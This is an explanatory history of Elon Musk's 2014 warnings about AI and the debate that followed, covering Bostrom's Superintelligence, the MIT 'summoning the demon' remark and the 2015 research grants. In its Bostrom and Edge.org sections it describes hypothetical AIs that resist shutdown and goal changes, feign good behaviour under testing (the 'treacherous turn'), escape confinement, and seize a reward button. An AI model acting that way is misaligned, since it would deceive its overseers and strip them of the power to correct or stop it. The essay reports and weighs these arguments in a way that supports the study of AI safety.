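# Elon Musk's 2014 Warnings about AI: "Summoning the Demon" and What Followed

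## From DeepMind investor to public warning, 2012 to August 2014

Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the electric-car maker Tesla, began warning publicly in 2014 that artificial intelligence (AI) could threaten humanity's survival. His best-known warning came that October, when he told an audience at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that with AI "we're summoning the demon." By then he had been investing in AI companies for about two years. A small circle of philosophers and researchers had developed the argument behind his warnings over the previous decade or so, and Musk encountered it in a conversation in 2012 and again in a book in 2014. In 2015 he gave $10 million for research into AI safety and helped found OpenAI, the company that later released ChatGPT.

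*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) means AI that can do most intellectual tasks at least as well as people, whereas narrow AI is built for one task. As an example of narrow AI, Musk (2024), in his *Complaint* against OpenAI, used Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the chess champion Garry Kasparov but could only play chess. A *superintelligence* is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field.

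An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, executive director of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), named extinction first when the journalist Richard Sergay asked him to define the term. If a few million people lived on forever under machines they could not overrule, that would count as a drastic loss of potential.

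The *control problem* is how to ensure that an AI more capable than its makers does what they intend. In court in April 2026, Musk compared a future AI to a very smart child, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Elon Musk takes stand in trial vs. Sam Altman* (2026). Once the child grows up, "you can't control that child," he said, but you can instill values such as honesty beforehand.

### Lunch at the rocket factory

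In 2012 Musk's reputation had little to do with AI. He had made his name with the online payment company PayPal, and people knew him for rockets, electric cars and a plan to settle Mars. In a June 2008 interview with the museum The Henry Ford, he recalled asking himself in college which problems would most affect the future of humanity. He had picked the internet, sustainable energy and space exploration, but not AI. AI also gave people little reason for fear at the time. Metz, Weise and colleagues recall in *Ego, fear and money* (2023), a New York Times history of the AI business, that the celebrated result was a system that identified cats on YouTube with 16% accuracy.

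Demis Hassabis wanted to build far more general AI. A neuroscientist, video-game designer and former junior chess star, he had co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, with the investor Peter Thiel as its first major backer. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught AI researcher fixated on what could go wrong with such machines, had introduced him to Thiel. DeepMind therefore came out of the same small circle that feared the technology it was trying to build. Metz and colleagues write that DeepMind's founders believed their understanding of the risks made them uniquely placed to protect the world from them.

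Musk and Hassabis met at a conference held by Thiel's investment fund. Hassabis then arranged a tour of the SpaceX plant in Hawthorne, California, where the two talked over lunch in the canteen, though accounts of what they said differ.

Walter Isaacson, Musk's biographer, gives one version in *The control key* (Time, 2023). Musk told Hassabis that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness through a world war, an asteroid strike or a collapse of civilization. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list of threats, since machines might surpass people and perhaps decide to dispose of them. Musk sat silent for almost a minute and concluded that Hassabis might be right. In Metz and colleagues' version, Hassabis replied that the Mars plan would work so long as superintelligent machines did not follow the colonists and destroy them there too. Musk was speechless because he had not thought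 of that.

In Maureen Dowd's 2017 account in Vanity Fair, by contrast, Musk is already worried about AI when he comes to lunch. Hassabis says he is working on the most important project in the world, superintelligent AI. Musk counters that AI is one of the reasons to colonize Mars, since people will need a refuge if it turns on them. Hassabis, amused, answers that the AI would simply follow them there.

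Nobody published a record of the lunch at the time. Dowd wrote about it five years later, and Isaacson and the Times reporters eleven years later. In his 2024 complaint, Musk supports the later accounts, saying that Hassabis stressed the dangers and that he grew "increasingly concerned" afterward. But the complaint came a few months after Isaacson's biography, and a sentence in it about Musk's arguments in 2013 matches Isaacson's wording almost exactly, so it is hardly independent evidence.

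Musk's statements from nearer the time are a better guide. The interview transcribed in Fresh Dialogues' *Elon Musk* took place on January 22, 2013, at most about a year after the lunch. Asked whether innovation had slowed down, he disagreed and listed likely breakthroughs, naming AI between genomics and the flying car without any warning about it. Together with the 2008 list, this fits better with Hassabis having only recently given him something to think about than with Musk already planning an escape from AI. The evidence is thin, though, because people leave things out of interviews.

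### The investments, and the attempt to stop Google

According to Isaacson, Musk soon invested $5 million in DeepMind as a way to monitor what it was doing. That was more than twice Thiel's original stake of about $2.25 million, and it broke Musk's informal rule against investing in companies he did not run. He later invested in Vicarious, a California start-up that also hoped to build human-level AI.

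Within weeks of the lunch, Musk described DeepMind to Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, and the two were soon arguing about whether AI was dangerous at all. At the end of 2013, Musk learned that Google meant to buy the company. According to the complaint, he and Luke Nosek, another PayPal co-founder, tried to raise money for a rival purchase and spent an hour on the phone urging Hassabis not to sell. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told Hassabis. They failed, and news of the sale to Google broke in January 2014.

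Google paid $650 million for DeepMind, by Metz and colleagues' account. Facebook had offered the founders more but would not accept their conditions, which were a ban on military use of DeepMind's technology and an independent board to oversee any AGI. Why they turned Musk down is less clear. An online review of Sebastian Mallaby's DeepMind history *The Infinity Machine* attributes the decision mainly to computing power, which Google could credibly promise and Musk might not have been able to pay for. Mallaby also questions Musk's motive. In passages the reviewer quotes, he writes that Musk wanted DeepMind "allegedly to safeguard it for humanity" and stayed bitter for a year after losing, though that bitterness doesn't rule out sincere concern. The bid shows that Musk took DeepMind's prospects seriously enough to try to outbid Google months before he said anything alarming on television.

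On June 17, 2014, CNBC asked Musk about Vicarious. He said he was not looking for a return on his AI investments and added, "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on." Weiss (2014) reports the exchange in *Elon Musk*, a report for the magazine Entrepreneur. Musk went on to say that there was potentially a dangerous outcome. When the presenters asked what he meant, he said, "There have been movies about this, you know, like Terminator." Fortune (2017) quoted the remark three years later.

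In the *Terminator* films, a defense network called Skynet becomes self-aware and tries to exterminate humankind. Some people who already took the risk seriously disliked the comparison because it leads listeners to imagine an evil machine, and anyone who finds evil machines silly can then dismiss the whole subject. But Musk's explanation was closer to their view than the film's title suggests, because he was talking about accidents. He pointed out that the people who built the system in the movie had not expected that outcome, and he quoted Monty Python's line that nobody expects the Spanish Inquisition. He did not explain how such an accident would happen, and when asked which dangers anyone could do something about, he answered, "I don't know."

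One of the presenters, Kelly Evans, suggested escaping to Mars. "The AI will chase us there pretty quickly," Musk replied. This is Hassabis's retort from the canteen, and the CNBC interview seems to be its first public appearance. Musk's use of it suggests that he remembered the exchange, but doesn't settle which man raised AI first at that lunch, since Hassabis says the line in both the Times and the Vanity Fair versions.

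Some who read the interview at the time pointed out that Musk's investment sat awkwardly with his warnings. DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, so his money sped up progress toward the thing he said he feared, whatever his intentions. The usual defense, that somebody else would have paid, is weaker than it sounds in DeepMind's case, because by late 2012 Thiel had stopped investing, finding the company too expensive, and it was short of money. What Musk said about DeepMind may also have had more effect than his investment. Mallaby's reviewer thinks Musk's bragging to Page possibly helped prompt Google's purchase, though Metz and colleagues credit a demonstration of DeepMind's software playing Atari games.

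Mustafa Suleyman, another of DeepMind's founders, saw no contradiction in building a technology while worrying about it. He told the Times that the benefits were huge and that the goal was "to mitigate the downsides." That defense works for someone who directs the development, but Musk did not. His stake let him watch the company for perhaps two years, until Google bought all of it and left him with a profit he had said he did not want.

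### The argument of *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, published *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies* in July 2014, a few weeks after the CNBC interview. The book described a mechanism by which AI could become dangerous, which Musk had not been able to give the presenters.

Bostrom's *Superintelligence* opens with a fable. Some sparrows, tired after days of nest-building, imagine how easy life would be with an owl to help them, look after the old and the young, and watch for the cat. The flock is delighted and sets off to find an owl egg. Scronkfinkle, a bad-tempered, one-eyed sparrow, asks whether they shouldn't first learn how to tame an owl. The elder in charge answers that taming sounds very difficult, so they should find the egg first and deal with taming later. Two or three birds stay behind to work on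 taming. They find it very hard, especially without an owl to practice on, and they know the others may return with an egg at any time. Bostrom leaves the story unfinished and dedicates the book to Scronkfinkle and his followers.

Bostrom's argument starts with how fast a system's intelligence improves. He models this rate as the skilled effort going into improving the system, which he calls optimization power, divided by its recalcitrance, or how strongly it resists improvement: dI/dt = O/R. At first, human engineers supply all of O. Once the system is good enough at AI research to do much of the work itself, O rises along with I. If R stays constant, intelligence then grows exponentially, and if R falls, it grows even faster. If R instead rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel and intelligence grows at a steady rate. The outcome therefore depends heavily on R, which nobody had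 measured. Bostrom thought a transition to superintelligence lasting decades was unlikely and one lasting between hours and a few years was more plausible, but he did not claim that it would happen soon. The first project to go through such a transition might gain enough of a lead to overrule everyone else.

Bostrom argues that a highly intelligent machine would not necessarily be wise. His *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning whatever an agent wants for its own sake. In *Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes*, Pasick quotes his warning that we cannot assume a superintelligence will share our benevolence, curiosity or taste for simple pleasures. Bostrom thinks a machine could be built to value human welfare, but that it would be "probably technically easier" to build one that cares only about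 calculating the decimals of pi. The thesis concerns only what is possible, so it doesn't show that anyone will build the pi machine. The worry is that such a machine may be easier to build, because engineers can write the goal of calculating more digits in a line of code, and nobody knows how to do that with human welfare.

The next step is *instrumental convergence*, the claim that agents with very different goals would seek some of the same means. Whatever its goal, a machine is more likely to achieve it if it stays switched on, keeps anyone from altering that goal, becomes smarter, and acquires better technology and more resources. Bostrom's best-known illustration is an AI that runs a factory and has the final goal of making as many paperclips as possible. If it were superintelligent, it would turn first the Earth and then ever larger parts of the universe into paperclips or equipment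 for making them. It would have no hostility toward people, but they would be in the way, might switch it off, and are made of useful material. Setting a modest target does not obviously help, because a machine told to make exactly a million paperclips can never be quite certain that it has counted correctly, and it may go on building instruments to check.

Pasick retells a variant from Daniel Dewey, then a researcher at Bostrom's institute, in which a machine answers engineering questions and its makers press a button to reward each correct answer. If its goal is to get as many button presses as possible over the whole future, its best plan is to escape the laboratory, take control of the button and remove anything that might ever interfere, including people and asteroids.

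Bostrom argues in the book that testing may not reveal such tendencies, because of what he calls the treacherous turn. Once a machine with the wrong goal is clever enough to understand its situation, it can see that its makers will shut it down or change it if it misbehaves while it is weak. So it behaves well, and even better as it grows more capable, until it is strong enough that nobody can stop it. Safe and dangerous machines would both have spotless test records, so their makers couldn't use those records to tell them apart.

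Bostrom considers the control problem urgent because, unlike with most technologies, people couldn't rely on learning from accidents. A fast rise in machine intelligence would leave no time for that, and a machine's good behavior while it was weak would hide the warning signs. He sorts the possible remedies into limits on what the machine can do, such as confining it or installing tripwires, and attempts to shape its goals. He expects the limits to fail eventually against a machine much more intelligent than the people who set them, so the attempts to shape its goals have to succeed before it becomes superintelligent.

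The steps of the argument are not equally strong. Even if orthogonality and convergence are both right, disaster may not follow, because capability could rise slowly enough for people to catch a bad goal before the machine is good at hiding it. The conclusion holds only if capability rises very quickly or machines become skilled at deception very early, and in 2014 there was no machine on which to check either. Bostrom warns in his preface that many of the book's points are probably wrong. He was asking for preparation, which is justified at a much lower probability of disaster than predicting disaster would be.

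### Two tweets

On August 3, 2014, Musk wrote on Twitter that the book was "worth reading" and added, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In a second post that day, he wrote, "Hope we're not just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence," and said that this was unfortunately "increasingly probable." Pasick reproduces both posts.

Musk made different claims in the posts. His comparison with nuclear weapons concerns the size of the possible harm, not its likelihood. The word "potentially" matters, because the most impressive system DeepMind had shown publicly by then was one that could play the video game Space Invaders. As a claim about what a superintelligence might do, the comparison follows easily from Bostrom's argument, since a superintelligence might make plans and try to stop its owners from dismantling it, which a bomb cannot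 do.

The second post is about likelihood. A boot loader is the small program that loads the operating system when a computer starts up and then does nothing more. Musk was suggesting that humanity's role in history might be to start up its successor. He didn't say that the successor would kill anyone, though the line seems pessimistic. He called the prospect increasingly probable but gave no figure, date or reason. Bostrom's book doesn't establish that the odds were rising in the summer of 2014. That was Musk's own impression, and it may have come as much from what he had seen at DeepMind as from anything he had read.

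### Did the book change his mind?

Musk was probably worried about AI before he read Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which came out in July 2014. He had tried to keep DeepMind out of Google's hands around the turn of the year and had talked about *Terminator* on CNBC in June. He could have seen an advance copy, or picked up the argument elsewhere, since Bostrom had set out orthogonality and instrumental convergence in a 2012 paper. The Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over?* notes that Musk also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention* (2013), which likewise warns that a goal-seeking machine would try to preserve itself and gather resources. Hassabis had come to know these ideas through Yudkowsky's circle, on which Bostrom also drew, so Musk's lunch with Hassabis and Bostrom's book were less independent of each other than they look.

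It is unclear exactly when Musk joined the advisory board of Cambridge's CSER. In late October 2014 CSER wrote that he had joined "several months ago," which suggests the summer or earlier. But CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), a short notice from August 5 about the first tweet, introduces Bostrom as a member of the center's board and does not mention Musk being an adviser. He may not have joined yet, or CSER may simply have left it out. Either way, he joined an organization concerned with existential risk within, at most, a few months of reading Bostrom.

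One remark might be older than any of these. In an undated interview with Nathan Gardels, in *Innovations That Will Change Your Life*, Musk lists obstacles to a good future and adds one that he says he hesitates to mention: "I hope the AI (artificial intelligence) is nice to us." He also says that China has just lifted its one-child policy, which could mean either the relaxation Beijing announced in November 2013 or the policy's abolition two years later. If the earlier date is right, this would be his first known public expression of unease about AI, well before the book. Musk later traced his interest in AI back to college. Talking to Sam Altman in Y Combinator's *Elon Musk on How to Build the Future*, he listed five things he had thought about there, adding genetics and AI to the three he had named in 2008. The 2008 list deserves more trust, since he gave it before he had any stake in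 having always cared about AI. Even if the later list is accurate, it shows only that he thought AI was important in college, not that he feared it.

Hassabis probably prompted Musk's worry in 2012, and Bostrom's book probably confirmed and strengthened it. The book certainly made the worry more specific. In June Musk could not name a danger that anyone might act on. By August he was suggesting that AI could be more dangerous than nuclear weapons. In an undated video clip, *Artificial Intelligence is scary. Elon Musk explains why*, he again says that he invested in AI companies to keep an eye on them, but he no longer mentions Skynet. Instead, he describes the danger as a "bad utility function," a badly chosen rule for scoring outcomes, in a computer that "will do exactly what its goal is."

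## The "summoning the demon" remark of October 2014 and the replies to it

By October 2014 Musk had begun to explain the danger in Bostrom's terms. At Vanity Fair's New Establishment Summit in San Francisco, he told Walter Isaacson that machine intelligence was advancing much faster than almost anyone realized, "even within Silicon Valley." The International Business Times dates the talk to October 8, while Emerj, which later cataloged Musk's statements about AI, gives October 6. Isaacson asked why fast progress was dangerous. According to Shortlist's *Real life Tony Stark fears AI could 'delete' humans*, Musk described a superintelligent machine engaged in "recursive self-improvement," repeatedly using its intelligence to make itself smarter. He said such a machine would have a very bad effect if its utility function was detrimental to humanity. His example was a machine whose function was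 to get rid of spam email and which decided that the best way was to get rid of humans.

Musk's spam filter example resembles Bostrom's paperclip factory. The machine does what its makers asked, and it harms people only because they are the source of spam. Musk was describing a machine that was already superintelligent and had been given a trivial goal. Geier (2014), in *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you*, took him to mean that the danger could come from the program people already use to delete junk mail, but an ordinary spam filter can't plan anything.

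The audience laughed. Isaacson asked Musk whether he read too much science fiction, and Musk said, "Yes, that's possible. Probably." He had half joked about the subject before. Emerj points to a video from April 2014 in which the investor Steve Jurvetson says that SpaceX's data center is called Cyberdyne Systems, after the company that creates Skynet in the *Terminator* films.

### The answer at MIT

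On Friday, October 24, Musk spoke at a symposium for the centennial of MIT's aeronautics and astronautics department. The department head interviewed him on stage, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk Interviewed at MIT Centennial Celebration, October 2014* (2014), and they talked about rockets, Mars, Tesla's cars and high-speed travel through tubes. AI came up when an audience member asked about it, a little over an hour into the recording.

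The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* reports the whole exchange. The questioner asked whether Musk planned to enter the field, what he thought of AI in general, and whether it was anywhere near ready. Musk answered only the second question. He said people should be very careful with AI, and that if he had to guess at "our biggest existential threat," it was "probably that." He was increasingly leaning toward regulatory oversight, "maybe at the national and international level," to keep people from doing something very foolish. He then said, "With artificial intelligence we're summoning the demon," and reminded the audience of the stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon, which he said "doesn't work out."

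The questioner concluded that no HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be going to Mars. Musk replied that HAL would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what he had in mind. Miriam Kramer of Live Science noticed that he was so caught up in the subject that he had to ask the next person to repeat her question.

Published versions of the remark differ slightly. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, used The Washington Post's wording, which ends "Didn't work out." Oxford Martin School's *Tesla boss Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence development is 'summoning the demon'* has the same ending. The Daily Dot, Live Science and Emerj, which links to MIT's own video, have "doesn't." The present tense is a little stronger because it makes the ending a rule instead of something that happened in a few stories. The paraphrases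 changed more than the transcripts did. Kedmey wrote that Musk had warned "in no uncertain terms" and called for an international regulatory framework, but Musk had offered a guess, qualified with "probably," and an inclination, qualified with "maybe."

### The demon as an argument

The summoner in these stories knows that demons are dangerous, so he brings a pentagram and holy water. His mistake is being sure that they will work. Musk was warning about similar confidence among the people building AI, rather than the chance that an AI might happen to turn out wicked. His remark describes the control problem, and the pentagram is a fair stand-in for confinement and the other limits that Bostrom expected to fail against a much smarter machine.

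Musk left out why a machine would come into conflict with people. A demon is hostile from the start, but Bostrom needed orthogonality and instrumental convergence to explain how a machine could be deadly even if nobody had made it hostile. Someone who knew only the MIT remark could fairly object that engineers don't put malice into software. The spam example addresses that objection, but it got far less attention than the demon.

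He also left out the remedy on which Bostrom relied most, which was to shape the machine's goals. Programmers have some say in those goals, but a summoner can't choose a demon's. Taken literally, the moral of the demon stories is not to summon anything, but Musk was not against advancing AI, as he told Robin Li, the head of the search company Baidu, at the Boao Forum in China in March 2015. According to Emerj, he compared AI to nuclear energy, which is easy to release and very difficult to contain safely, and said that people should put "vastly more effort" into AI safety than into advancing AI. Nuclear energy is a better comparison than a demon because it is possible to contain.

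At MIT Musk gave no evidence that anyone was close to building a superintelligence or that attempts to control one would fail. Old stories about summoning demons aren't evidence either, because storytellers tend to choose plots in which the pentagram fails. Musk also didn't compare AI with nuclear war or pandemics, which he needed to do to show that it was the biggest threat. Emerj suggests that he may have got the demon image from Daniel Suarez's novel *Daemon*, which he had mentioned on Twitter in August. That is possible, but pentagrams and holy water come from much older stories.

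### The deleted comment

On November 14, Edge.org, a site where scientists and writers comment on one another's ideas, published a talk by the computer scientist Jaron Lanier that was partly a response to warnings by Musk and the physicist Stephen Hawking. A comment by Musk appeared beneath the talk and disappeared within minutes, according to Business Insider, but a screenshot soon circulated on Reddit.

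SlashGear's *Elon Musk's Private Warning On AI* gives a long version of the text. Musk wrote that progress in AGI, as distinct from narrow AI, was "incredibly fast" and "growing at a pace close to exponential," and that people without "direct exposure to groups like Deepmind" had no idea how fast. He put the risk of "something seriously dangerous happening" in the five-year timeframe, or "10 years at most." He wrote that he was normally "super pro technology," had never raised the issue until recent months, and was not crying wolf about something he didn't understand, and that others were worried too. He said the leading AI companies recognized the danger and had taken great steps to ensure safety, but he wrote that it "remains to be seen" whether they could, as they believed, shape and control digital superintelligences and keep bad ones from escaping onto the internet.

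Some readers suspected a hoax. One commenter in *Musk on AGI Timeframes*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, guessed that a crank had emailed Edge under Musk's name, because "10 years at most" sounded too overconfident to be his. Bednar (2014) reports that Musk's representatives confirmed to the news site Re/code that the comment was genuine. They explained that he had emailed it to John Brockman, Edge's founder, without meaning it for publication. He planned to write something longer. Because he did not write the email for the public, it is good evidence that he meant what he had been telling audiences.

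The email also makes clear that the man with the pentagram in Musk's remark stands for the companies that believe they can control superintelligences. Business Insider put "Killer Robots" in its headline, though Musk had written about software and the internet and had not mentioned robots.

His forecast is ambiguous. The LessWrong post points out that "something seriously dangerous" could mean anything from the flash crash of 2010, when share prices briefly collapsed amid automated trading, to a machine that turns the universe into paperclips. It is also unclear whether Musk meant that a disaster would happen within ten years or only that there would be a real risk of one by then. The difference affects how his forecast compares with those of AI researchers. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* cites a survey of the most-cited living AI scientists,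 whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, 50% by 2050 and 90% by 2070. Musk's view was close to theirs if he meant only that there would be a real risk by 2024, but he was much more confident than they were if he meant that a disaster would happen by then.

The only evidence Musk offered was his access to DeepMind, which readers couldn't check. A LessWrong commenter with a technical background in AI replied that DeepMind's work was still narrow AI and that the remaining hurdles were not "5-10 year hurdles."

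Even people who shared Musk's fear rejected the claim about exponential progress. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, wrote its response to the Edge discussion. He argued that some parts of AI had advanced quickly and others had not, and that most had no measure of progress to which anyone could fit a curve. He was answering the physicist Lee Smolin, who thought the warnings rested on Moore's law, the steady growth in the power of computer chips, but the argument applies equally to Musk's claim.

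### Lanier's drones

In *The Myth Of AI*, Lanier (2014) argues that people who look forward to machines taking over and people who dread it make the same mistake of thinking of AI as a new kind of creature. He calls this a religious idea and thinks it already does harm. His main example is automatic translation. The programs match phrases against huge collections of translations made by people. Because slang and news change every day, these collections need constant updating, and companies gather new examples from millions of translators without paying for them. When a company presents the result as an independent intelligence, customers lose sight of the translators. Lanier compares this to telling people to build pyramids for a god when the benefit goes to an elite.

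Musk could have accepted all of that and still been right about superintelligence. Lanier addresses the warning more directly with a thought experiment in which somebody finds a way to 3-D print cheap drones that can kill. In one case teenagers or terrorists print them and send them out, and in another an AI does the same. Lanier asks what difference it makes. He argues that the harm comes from the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, so society should work out how to stop people from doing harm with such devices. He thinks worrying about the algorithm is a distraction, especially as no algorithm good enough to run the attack exists.

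Muehlhauser replied that Lanier's argument was like saying humans rule the planet because of their actuators and not their intelligence. His objection seems right for a superintelligence. The police can outthink teenagers, trace their printers and cut off their supplies, but they couldn't count on doing that to something smarter than themselves. If they banned the drones, it might find another weapon. Lanier's argument is stronger for any less capable system, because restricting the weapon helps no matter who is using it.

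Musk came close to addressing Lanier's question in a September 2015 interview with CNN Money, which Emerj quotes. He said the danger would be "a huge server bank in a dark vault," with every networked camera and microphone as its eyes and ears, rather than an obvious walking, talking robot. This description doesn't explain how the machine would act on the world, which is what Lanier had asked.

Lanier also objected to arguments from acceleration. He said that someone who doesn't know how far away a goal is can't conclude that he will reach it soon just because he is speeding up. Lanier was talking about brain science, but this is a good answer to Musk's email, and none of Musk's defenders on Edge rebutted it.

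### Would a machine want anything?

The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote on Edge that stories of AI disaster project "a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He argued that being smart is not the same as wanting something. Despots want power because of how natural selection shaped humans, and intelligent machines needn't share that history. This is a strong objection to Musk's image of AI as a demon. Muehlhauser replied that Pinker had in effect accepted the orthogonality thesis, and that nobody at MIRI expected machines to be despots. They worried about instrumental convergence, which doesn't depend on any urge to dominate.

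Kevin Kelly, a co-founder of the magazine Wired, didn't see what an AI would gain by making itself impossible to alter. Muehlhauser answered that an AI is more likely to achieve its goal if the goal stays the same. Kelly had also written that, as far as he could tell, AIs had not yet made a decision their creators regretted. As a counterexample, Muehlhauser cited the automated trading programs that nearly bankrupted Knight Capital faster than any person could react.

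Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the standard AI textbook, joined the discussion later that month and put the argument in engineering terms. He argued that when a system chooses values for *n* variables but its objective depends on only *k* of them, it will often set the others to extremes, because their values don't affect the objective. For instance, a car told only to minimize travel time might drive faster than its passengers can bear. Russell compared this to King Midas, who got exactly what he asked for. The comparison fits better than Musk's demon because the harm in the Midas story doesn't depend on malice.

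These replies answer the logic of Pinker's and Kelly's arguments, but they don't show that real machines would pursue a single objective so relentlessly.

### Too early to worry

Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded the company that makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, told everyone to relax in Robohub's *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (2014), calling it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years." He thought people outside the field had confused progress in one technique with progress toward intelligence as a whole. With deep learning, which trains layered networks on many examples, a machine could detect a cat in a picture, but it didn't know what a cat was, or that cats are more like dogs than like salamanders, and it had no goals of its own. A Roomba circles a dirty patch until the noise of dirt in its suction system dies down, but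 it can't tell a person from any other obstacle and doesn't know that houses exist.

Brooks did not expect faster computers to close the gap. Winged aircraft had been flying for more than a century before researchers got one to land on a branch like a bird, and they did it mainly by working out the mathematics of stalling. Brooks (2015) named the error he had in mind in his title, *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*. When a person does something difficult, others can reasonably assume that the person also understands a good deal about related things, but a machine may have no such understanding. Musk could be accused of this error if DeepMind's game-playing programs were what had alarmed him.

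Brooks is less convincing about dates. He cites a study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 predictions of human-level AI made since 1950. They found no difference between the predictions of experts and non-experts, and the predictions strongly tended to place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead. Brooks concluded that "no one knows, they just guess." But that would also mean nobody knew it would take centuries. Russell made a similar point with an example from physics. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting power from atoms as "moonshine," and the next day Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Rutherford's mistake is a reason not to rely heavily on experts' confidence about AI, though it doesn't show that they are wrong.

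Muehlhauser's argument didn't depend on human-level AI arriving soon. He and Bostrom expected it later than the scientists in the survey did, but they wanted safety work to start because they thought that work would take several decades. Their real disagreement with Brooks was over whether anyone could do useful work that far ahead.

In 2015 Andrew Ng, then Baidu's chief scientist, compared worrying about evil AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. It might become a serious problem one day, he said, but nobody had even landed on Mars, and he saw no productive way to work on the problem yet. But overpopulation builds up slowly and visibly, so settlers could deal with it when it appeared. Bostrom's case for urgency was that people might not get that chance with a dangerous AI. Russell later compared developing AI to preparing to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will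 breathe there. Which comparison is better depends on how quickly an AI would become dangerous once it existed, which neither Ng nor Russell could measure.

Roger McNamee, a technology investor quoted by The Christian Science Monitor, thought Musk had his priorities wrong. He called worrying about AI "irrelevant" given mass surveillance, unwinnable wars and a good chance that people would pollute the Earth beyond repair before AI worked. Muehlhauser's article contains a reasonable answer. Thousands of researchers and policymakers were already working on climate change and only a handful on the safety of advanced AI, so an extra person could do more good in AI safety. That can be true even if climate change is the worse problem, as long as the risk from AI is not tiny.

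### Dinner in Palo Alto

On November 19, 2014, five days after Lanier's talk appeared, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, had Musk to dinner at his home in Palo Alto with two of Facebook's AI researchers and two other executives. One of the guests, Yann LeCun, who led Facebook's AI lab, described the dinner to Metz (2018) for *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and the Feud Over Killer Robots*. The Facebook side tried to convince Musk that he was wrong, and he told the table, "I genuinely believe this is dangerous." Neither Musk nor Zuckerberg would talk about the dinner in detail, and LeCun's published recollection doesn't include the arguments. LeCun later argued in public, much as Pinker had, that the urge to dominate comes from evolution and that machines won't have it unless people build it in.

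Zuckerberg gave his own reasons in 2017, when he called Musk's views "pretty irresponsible." He thought that panicking so early could threaten the benefits of AI, such as self-driving cars and better health care. A false alarm would cause deaths if it delayed a technology that prevents car crashes. Neither Muehlhauser nor Russell had dealt with this objection on Edge. Musk replied on Twitter that Zuckerberg's "understanding of the subject is limited," which did not address the objection. Hassabis told Metz that he found both men's views extreme.

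Musk could have answered that his warning was about AGI, and that self-driving cars need only narrow AI. He acted as if he believed this when, a few weeks after the dinner, he phoned LeCun to ask for the names of top AI researchers who could work on Tesla's self-driving cars.

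## The $10 million research donation and the founding of OpenAI, 2015

In January 2015 Musk began funding research on the danger he had been describing. That month the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a Boston non-profit that volunteers had started the year before, held a conference in Puerto Rico on the future of AI.

FLI also published an open letter, much milder than Musk's talk of demons, that called for research on making AI "robust and beneficial" as well as more capable. An accompanying document listed research questions, such as how to prove that a program meets its specification, how to make sure the specification is what people actually want, and how to regain control of a system that goes wrong. The letter didn't call for AI development to stop or slow down, so people who thought Musk was exaggerating could sign it. LeCun, who had tried to change Musk's mind over dinner two months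 earlier, signed it, as did Hassabis and Russell.

On January 15, Musk pledged $10 million to FLI for "a global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity" (Galef, 2015, *Elon Musk donates $10M to our research program*).

### Where the money went

FLI set aside about $6 million of the pledge for a first round of grants and invited proposals. Musk had required that the money go out at $2 million a year for three years, so any project that lasted only one or two years would leave part of the third year's money unspent. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which had just made AI risk one of its priorities, added $1,186,000, which got around this problem and paid for strong proposals that FLI would otherwise have had to reject. Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic, helped review the applications.

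On July 1 FLI announced 37 winning projects from almost 300 proposals. Tegmark (2015), in *And the winners are…*, put their total funding at about $7 million over three years. Subtracting Open Philanthropy's share leaves a little under $6 million from Musk, roughly three-fifths of his pledge.

The largest grant was $1.5 million, according to Engadget's *Elon Musk-backed project grants $7 million to AI researchers* (2015). Oxford University's *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015) reports a £1 million grant made jointly to Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and to CSER in Cambridge, which is almost certainly the same grant. Musk was therefore helping to fund both the institute run by Bostrom, who had written *Superintelligence*, and a center that Musk himself advised. However, a review panel chose the winners, and few other centers worked on the subject in 2015.

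One of the smaller grants, $49,310, went to AI Impacts, a small project that studies when and how advanced AI might arrive. According to Grace (2015), in *New funding for AI Impacts*, the grant paid for another year of work, with enough money for one part-time researcher.

Three of the projects tried to get machines to learn what people want by watching how they behave. This was an attempt to solve Russell's King Midas problem, that engineers may not be able to write down everything people care about. Russell led one of these projects himself. A project at MIRI dealt directly with superintelligent systems. Others had less to do with Musk's warning, including a study of AI's effect on the economy and one on keeping weapons under human control.

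Tegmark, FLI's president, told Carrier Management (2015) that until then "all the investments have been about making the systems more intelligent." Open Philanthropy also regarded the program as a first, because it offered mainstream academics money specifically for AI safety. But it thought some of the projects would probably have found funding elsewhere, and it did not expect to be able to judge their success with confidence.

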